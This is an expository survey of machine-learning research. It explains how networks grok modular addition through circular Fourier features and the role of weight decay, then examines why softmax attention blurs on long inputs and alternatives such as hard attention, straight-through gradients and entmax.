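Each score is a sum of cosines, so it varies smoothly with the angles, but it varies very fast with the number a on an ordinary line. The wave with frequency 52, for example, changes sign at almost every step because 52 is nearly half of 113. The network can learn this fast wave directly because it has separate weights for each symbol and can place each number anywhere. If it received a as a quantity, it would have to build the wave out of slow ones. Tancik and colleagues supplied waves as inputs by hand to make fast functions easy to learn, whereas here training finds suitable waves itself.

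The learned positions are also far apart. On a single circle of radius 1 with k = 1, neighbours are 0.056 apart. On all five circles, the two closest numbers are 2.2 apart, and a typical pair is 3.2 apart. A gently sloping function can take completely different values at points this far apart, so the network doesn't need steep slopes to compute the rule.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the scores. Keeping only the five frequencies in the scores cut the loss by 70%, so the other parts had been slightly harmful. Removing the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry the five waves raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives every answer the same probability. Networks with other random starts used other frequencies, usually three or four. Among the networks they trained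 with weight decay, every one that learned the rule used some version of this algorithm, including two-layer networks and networks for the divisors 53 and 109.

### What happens during the plateau

The network trained by Nanda and colleagues fitted its training pairs within 1,400 epochs but improved on unseen pairs only after about 9,400. Once they knew which five waves the final network used, they measured those waves at earlier stages of training. One measure was the training loss after removing the waves from the scores. During the first 1,400 epochs this loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was fitting the data without the waves. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it rose, while the ordinary training loss stayed flat. The network was gradually shifting from memorised answers to the circular algorithm, and its squared weights shrank at the same time.

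From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the weights shrank faster and the memorised parts disappeared. The algorithm was already in place, but accuracy on unseen pairs jumped during this last phase because memorised answers had until then added errors on those pairs. As with the plateau in learning parity, the network had been making progress that did not show up in its accuracy.

These measures require knowing the finished algorithm. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would happen, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes such measures as typically applied in retrospect.

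*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how two-layer networks select the waves. Several frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner depends on each one's initial strength and how well its phases match. Weight decay later removes the losing frequencies, which had distorted the result.

### Why small weights favour the rule

The network probably shifts from memorising to the circular algorithm because memorising requires larger weights. Each memorised pair is a separate fact, so the weights needed for memorising grow with the number of training pairs, while the algorithm needs the same weights for any number of pairs. With enough data, the algorithm requires smaller weights than memorising, so weight decay pushes the network towards it even though both fit the training pairs. The network still memorises first because that is quicker to learn.

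The experiments by Nanda and colleagues fit this explanation. When trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs, the network did not learn the rule within 40,000 epochs, but with 60% or more it learned it straight away. With a divisor of 53 instead of 113, there are only about 840 training pairs, so memorising them takes less weight. The weight decay used for 113 was too weak in this case, but the network learned the rule when the decay was five times as strong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the same account correctly predicted ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the rule loses it when training continues on too few examples.

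This contradicts the simple form of the usual explanation, in which small weights lead to smooth functions rather than discrete rules. Here small weights led to the discrete rule, as they did in Mingard's network for the parity of four bits, although this network encodes a few smooth waves instead of a logical formula. The preference for smooth functions can still hold if we measure smoothness in the space where the network has placed the numbers.

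Again, one of the two preferences in the usual explanation can occur without the other. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, which favours having few nonzero weights. None of those networks learned the rule. The researchers suggest that the waves have to be spread over many neurons, which this penalty discourages. They tried only three strengths, so a weaker penalty might have worked. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and so encourages spreading, learned the rule at two of the three rates tested.

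### Large starts that shrink slowly

Weight decay also helps explain why the rule comes so late. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, propose that networks generalise best when the overall size of their weights is near some critical value. A network that starts with larger weights quickly finds a nearby solution that fits only the training data. After that the gradient is almost zero, and weight decay slowly shrinks the weights as e^(−γt), where γ is its strength. Getting from the starting size w₀ to the critical size w_c then takes

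t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

Halving the weight decay, γ, should therefore double the delay. In a test with networks whose weights started at twice their usual size, the time to fit the training data did not depend on γ, while the time to fit unseen data was inversely proportional to it. The same relation held for the transformer learning addition modulo 113 as γ varied about a hundredfold. When Liu and colleagues kept that transformer's weights at 0.8 times their usual starting size throughout training, accuracy on training and unseen pairs rose almost together.

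Using few examples and large starting weights can also delay generalisation on ordinary data. A network that classified film reviews normally improved on unseen reviews early in training. With 1,000 training reviews and starting weights six times the usual size, it fitted the training data within 100 steps but began to generalise only around step 1,000. The jump in performance on unseen data was weaker than in arithmetic.

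Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved a version of this. Suppose all weights of a network with L layers start α times as large as usual. Any small change in their direction then changes the output by a factor of α^L more than usual, so the network can fit the data while hardly changing direction, as in the lazy regime. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the factor α to α·e^(−λt), which reaches 1 at

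t = ln α/λ

From then on, the network can fit the data only by changing the direction of its weights. Lyu and colleagues showed that for very large α, the network matches the kernel solution of the lazy regime at any fixed fraction of this time, even 99%. By 101% of this time, training has reached weights that satisfy the first-order conditions for being the smallest that fit the data. The proof requires smooth neurons and an initial output of zero.

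Their experiment, however, used a network of 1,024 ReLU neurons, which learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the pairs. It fitted the training pairs within a million steps and jumped to perfect accuracy on the others after about ten million. With a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.0001, weights that receive no gradient from the data take five million steps to shrink by a factor of e, so the delay is roughly as long as the formula suggests. Larger initial weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump.

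### Grokking while the weights grow

Delayed learning does not require shrinking weights. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. The network learned the rule late even though its weights grew throughout training. The researchers attribute the delay to the lazy regime, in which the network relies on its initial features. These suit the task badly, and the network learns better ones only later.

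To test this, they changed how lazy the network was without changing its starting weights. Multiplying a network's output by a large constant makes it lazier, because tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data. Multiplying by a small constant makes it less lazy. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, a factor of 0.15 almost eliminated the delay. Large starting weights may therefore matter mainly because they make a network lazy.

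Kumar and colleagues also changed the delay before generalisation by changing the target. In one experiment, they ranked the kernel's error patterns from fastest to slowest to learn and made the labels follow one of them. The network generalised at once with the first pattern, late with the 70th, and never with the 100th.

The networks of Nanda and colleagues never learned the rule without weight decay or some other regularisation. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that one cause is rounding errors, which appear as the classifier's scores keep growing. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. When the right answer's score exceeds every other by more than about 16, the computer therefore calculates a loss of exactly zero, and the gradient for the right answer vanishes. Learning then stops,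 sometimes before the network has made any progress on unseen pairs.

A network with two hidden layers learned addition modulo 113 from 40% of the pairs without weight decay when the exponential function in its loss was replaced with one that grows linearly for positive scores. Its weights still grew substantially. In a separate test, the network generalised without the long delay when the part of each gradient that merely scales up the scores was removed. Weight decay may therefore work in these tasks partly by keeping the scores within the range that the computer can handle.

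The theory of margins in classifiers shows that growing weights are compatible with a preference for small ones. But that theory covers neither the squared error that Kumar and colleagues used nor the modified loss of Prieto and colleagues, which falls only polynomially as the scores grow. In these two cases, no one has yet proved that the preference for small weights selects the rule.

Weight decay still seems to make the rule much easier to find. When Lyu and colleagues removed it but kept the usual classification loss, accuracy on unseen pairs reached 100%, but it rose gradually as the training time went from 10^100 to 10^10,000. They could simulate such times only by raising the learning rate as the loss fell. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) likewise describes weight decay as triggering or speeding up the move out of the lazy regime, which otherwise tends to come much later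 and less abruptly.

Two papers give weight decay a larger role. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) argues that weight decay causes networks to learn new features, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) finds that a threshold in weight decay determines whether waves form in a two-layer network. The second result may depend on the loss and the amount of data, since other two-layer networks have learned modular addition without weight decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) called the causal link between weight size and the delay unclear, and the 2026 results do not fully settle the question.

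### Sudden learning of gentle functions

How abruptly accuracy jumps is unrelated to how sharp the learned function is. Lyu and colleagues produced an equally abrupt jump with a network whose output is always linear in its input, and so has no kinks. The label depended on 3 of the 100,000 numbers in each input, and the network was trained on 256 examples. It quickly fitted them by spreading small weights over all the numbers. Much later, it switched to a solution with few nonzero weights, which also classified new examples correctly.

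Another of their examples was a multiplication table with 97 rows and columns, scaled to values between 0 and 1. Neighbouring entries differ by about 0.01 at most. The model was trained on 5% of the entries and fitted them in about ten steps, but filled in zeros everywhere else. The error on the remaining entries fell only after about a million steps. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found late generalisation even in linear regression, which can only fit functions without bends.

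Longer training can also make generalisation worse. Lyu and colleagues chose data for which the early kernel solution was correct. The network at first classified all new examples correctly, but after much longer training its accuracy on them fell to nearly 50%. Small weights help only when the network can represent the true rule with them.

Networks can also learn modular addition without any delay. Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-bit code instead of the list of 113 entries. This made the pairs harder to memorise, and accuracy on training pairs and unseen pairs rose together without weight decay. Teney and colleagues found that learning the activation functions for each task could also remove the delay. They take this as evidence that the delay comes from a mismatch between the network and the data. The rule was just as discrete in these experiments, so its sharpness cannot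 be the cause of the delay.

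## Attention that must pick one item

The network for modular addition always chooses among the same 113 answers, but attention in a transformer has to choose among the items in its input, and there can be far more of these when the model is used than there were in training. Attention chooses with a smooth formula, which can be sharp enough to pick one item out of 16 but much too blurred to pick one out of 4,096.

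### A weighted average instead of a choice

An attention head uses three weight matrices to compute a query for the position it is working on, and a key and a value for every item it can draw on. The score s of an item is the dot product of the query and the item's key. The head outputs a weighted average of the values, in which item i has the weight

aᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + … + e^(sₙ/T))

This formula is the softmax, and T is its temperature. At a high temperature, all items get about equal weight. As T approaches zero, the item with the highest score gets all the weight, which researchers call hard attention. With two items, the softmax is the sigmoid function that classifiers use, applied to the difference between the two scores. The width of its ramp is proportional to T.

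A network can find the largest number in a list without a steep function, since max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y) never changes faster than its inputs. But if each item also has a colour and the network must give the colour of the item with the largest number, the correct answer jumps whenever an item of a different colour becomes the largest. A softmax can only approximate this jump with a continuous change.

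### How sharp the softmax has to be

Suppose the best item leads each of the n − 1 others by the same gap g. Its weight is then

1 / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−g/T))

For a weight of 99%, (n − 1)·e^(−g/T) must equal 1/99, so

g/T = ln(99·(n − 1))

If all the other items have equal scores, a softmax attention head must score the best item 7.3 higher than the rest to give it 99% of the weight among 16 items, and 12.9 higher among 4,096. With a gap of 7.3, the best of 4,096 items gets only 27% of the weight.

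The size of the weights limits the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that this gap is at most 2·σ_Q·σ_K·|x|·|y|. Here σ_Q and σ_K are the largest factors by which the query and key matrices stretch a vector, |x| is the length of the longest item vector, and |y| is the length of the vector from which the query is computed. Keeping 99% of the attention on the right item when going from 16 items to 4,096 requires a gap 1.77 times as large, so each matrix has to stretch vectors only about 33% more. This is a small increase compared with a network with one hidden layer, where making a ramp of fixed height 256 times narrower requires the product of the incoming and outgoing weights to grow 256-fold. But once the right item has 99% of the attention, training on 16 items puts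 little pressure on the matrices to grow even by this small amount.

The range of scores must widen much more if the gap between the two largest numbers shrinks as items are added. When n numbers are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the two largest are on average 1/(n + 1) apart, which is 0.059 for 16 numbers and 0.00024 for 4,096. If the score rises in proportion to the number, the range of scores has to be about 240 times as wide for 4,096 numbers as for 16 to keep the top two scores equally far apart on average.

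### Finding the largest of 16,384 items

Veličković and colleagues tested such a case, called maximum retrieval. Every item has a priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes, and the network must predict the class of the item with the highest priority. Their network had a single attention head, with ordinary layers before and after it. They trained it on sets of at most 16 items and tested it on larger ones, averaging the results over ten random starts.

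| Items | g/T needed for 99% | Weight on the best item if g/T stays at 7.3 | Accuracy in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 | 99% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 9.4 | 92% | 89.7% |
| 1,024 | 11.5 | 59% | 53.8% |
| 4,096 | 12.9 | 27% | 22.6% |
| 16,384 | 14.3 | 8% | 12.4% |

Guessing would give 10%. The last two columns agree more closely than the calculation justifies, because in the experiment the other items trailed the best one by different amounts, and the network could name the right class without putting most of its weight on the best item.

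Veličković and colleagues also proved that some decline is unavoidable. If the scores stay within a fixed range, every item's weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of items, n, grows. The scores in a transformer with a finite vocabulary stay within such a range however long the input is, because the layers are continuous and attention outputs are averages, which can't fall outside the range of the values averaged.

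The theorem doesn't rule out sharp attention at practical lengths, because the length at which attention must blur grows exponentially with the range of scores. In Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, the measured range on about 4,000 tokens of code averaged 5.7 across all heads, and the largest was 14.8. By the formula above, a head with the average range can put at most 7% of its weight on any one token at this length, while the head with the largest range could exceed 99%.

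They then lowered the temperature after training whenever the attention weights were too spread out. This raised accuracy at 4,096 items only slightly, from 22.6% to 24.9%. They warn that a temperature of zero can reduce accuracy, because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score.

### Soft and hard readings of the same weights

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, found a network for which hard reading works almost perfectly. The network compares each item with every rival and receives an exact bit that shows whether the rival has higher priority. It applies a learned test to this bit and the two classes, then counts the rivals that pass for each item. The largest item has a count of zero.

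In the soft version, each test is a sigmoid with an output between 0 and 1, and a softmax over the counts makes the final choice. Mohsenvand trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items. He then replaced each test with a strict yes or no and picked the item with the smallest count, without changing any weights. The table gives accuracies for 4,096 items.

| Network | Soft reading | Hard reading |
|---|---|---|
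| Softmax, Veličković and colleagues | 22.6% | – |
| Softmax, Mohsenvand's replication | 17.6% | 36.3% |
| Pairwise comparison, trained with soft counts | 42% | at least 99.96% |
| Pairwise comparison, trained with hard counts | – | at least 99.95% |

The figures in the last two rows of the hard column hold for all ten random starts and every size up to 16,384 items.

The soft count fails because tiny errors add up. The average output of the tests varied with the item's class by 0.0012 to 0.0027. This shifts a count by at most 0.04 over 15 rivals but by 5 to 11 over 4,095 rivals, although the true counts of the two largest items differ by only 1. Using strict tests instead removes the shift.

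So the network had learned the right rule, but the soft reading spoiled the result. However, its input already included a bit giving the exact comparison of two priorities, which is the sharpest part of the task. The network only had to learn to rely on that bit and ignore the classes.

### What a hard choice does not cure

Mohsenvand separates three ways in which soft attention fails on larger inputs. Hard reading fixes only one of them, the spreading of weight over more and more items. He studied this failure with the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if each attribute, such as colour, is either the same on all three or different on all three. Six small networks learned from tables of 8 cards to tell whether any two cards on the table complete a set with a card in hand. On a table of 364 cards, which has 66,066 pairs, their average accuracy was 72.0%, and three of the networks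 did no better than chance. Multiplying all attention scores by 8, equivalent to dividing the temperature by 8, raised the average to 99.7%. Hard reading gave 99.8%.

The scores also fail to separate items with very close priorities. In Mohsenvand's softmax networks for maximum retrieval, the score rose with priority, but each class had its own small offset. An item could therefore outscore one from another class whose priority was slightly higher, by up to 0.002 to 0.006 depending on the network. This hardly matters among 16 items, where the top two are typically 0.059 apart, but among 4,096 the offsets are far larger than the gap. Hard reading then puts all the weight on the wrong item. The offsets alone predicted each network's accuracy under hard reading to within about half a percentage point, which is strong evidence for this explanation. However, the replication fell up to 18.5 points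 short of the published softmax results, so the original networks may have had smaller offsets.

The remaining failure affects networks that apply the same layer repeatedly, because errors in the numbers they carry from loop to loop can build up. Mohsenvand trained such networks on depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph as far as it can before turning back. The task was to identify each node's parent, the node from which the search reached it. At the depths seen in training, the correct parent's score exceeded the highest other score by about 15. At greater depths, this margin fell to between −0.6 and 4.4, and the answer was wrong wherever the margin was negative. On graphs of 64 nodes, three such networks identified between 76% and 97% of parents correctly. Three others, which carried only yes-or-no bits between loops and rebuilt everything else from the input, identified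 every parent correctly. These three also received the nodes' positions only as comparisons, so the bits may not explain all of the improvement.

Hard comparisons are a poor fit for tasks that need arithmetic. To decide whether two line segments cross, a network has to multiply coordinates. A network that mixed hard and continuous parts reached 99.3% on this task, while one that only compared numbers stayed near chance, even when Mohsenvand supplied the product. Comparing through pairs in these looped networks also takes eight times as much computation when the number of items doubles.

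### Learning through a choice that has no gradient

Gradient descent gets no information from a hard choice. Raising a losing item's score slightly does not change the winner, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at an exact tie, where it does not exist. A very sharp softmax has almost the same problem. The derivative of an item's weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a)/T, where T is the temperature. At a fixed T, this is about 25 times smaller at a weight of 0.99 than at 0.5, and about 2,500 times smaller at 0.9999.

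In *LUCID*, Duvvuri, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed the effect with a one-layer transformer. They first trained it to copy ten digits, which requires each position to attend to itself. They then trained the same network to output running averages, which requires each position to attend to all earlier ones as well. As the network learned to copy, the derivatives of each item's attention weight with respect to the other items' scores shrank about a thousandfold. Its loss then stayed high on the averaging task. A head that has become sharp can therefore get stuck, and the shrinking gradient may also help explain why trained heads stop sharpening.

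Straight-through gradients avoid the problem by using different functions in the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, which computes the network's output, a test with input z gives exactly 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, replaces the test's derivative with the slope of a sigmoid, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). For z = −0.5, the output and the true derivative are both 0, but the substitute slope is 0.235. If a higher output would lower the loss, gradient descent raises z, and the test switches to 1 once z passes zero.

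The substitute is not the gradient of the function the network computes, so even a very small step may raise the loss. It also shrinks far from the threshold, to only 0.00005 at z = −10. Mohsenvand still used it successfully to train the pairwise network with hard counts from the first step. But the starting weights matter. If every test in his looped networks starts at 1, all counts are equal, all comparisons between them give the same result, and training never leaves that state.

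### Designs between soft and hard

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) turns every query and key into a string of 64 plus or minus signs. A query retrieves only the most recent item whose key matches it exactly. Two random strings match with probability 2^(−64), so at the start of training almost every query would match no key and the head would output zero.

Brösamle therefore uses straight-through gradients for the signs but begins with soft matching. At first, an item counts as a match if more than half of its signs agree with the query's. The threshold then rises until only an exact match passes, and finally the sigmoid steepens until it is almost a step function. After training on lists of 8 pairs, a two-layer network recalled an item's partner almost perfectly from lists of 4,096 pairs. In language modeling, a harder test, models with up to 834 million weights only matched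 ordinary transformers slightly more than half their size, and about 10% of the heads in the largest model never found a match.

Entmax, a relative of the softmax, can ignore items completely without making a hard choice. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, studied how it behaves on long inputs. In its simplest form, the weight of an item is

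aᵢ = max(0, sᵢ − τ)

where the threshold τ makes the weights add up to 1. If the best item leads all others by at least 1, it takes all the weight, whether there are 15 others or 4,095. The required gap no longer grows with n, though a score with the wrong offsets still picks the wrong item. Items with a weight of zero also receive no gradient through their scores.

A fixed temperature can make entmax drop too many relevant items from long inputs, because the range of scores tends to widen as items are added. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore let each attention head learn how its temperature should change with input length. After training on inputs of 64 tokens, their network recalled stored associations with 95.3% accuracy from inputs of about 65,000 tokens.

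Duvvuri and colleagues left the softmax at its ordinary temperature and corrected for the similarity between keys. When two keys are alike, a query for one also retrieves some of the other's value. Their method computes how similar the keys are to one another and subtracts the overlap, so the output can be precise while the softmax still passes back a useful gradient. With this correction, the one-layer transformer learned averaging within a few thousand steps.

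An attention head that is too sharp fails on tasks where many items matter. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to judge whether every number in a list is positive, using numbers mostly between −2 and 2. When a list contained a 70, attention put nearly all its weight there, and the network classified the whole list as positive. Neither entmax nor a higher temperature helped consistently. Performance improved when they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a power function whose exponent the network learns, so that a large score gets more weight without reducing the other weights to almost zero.
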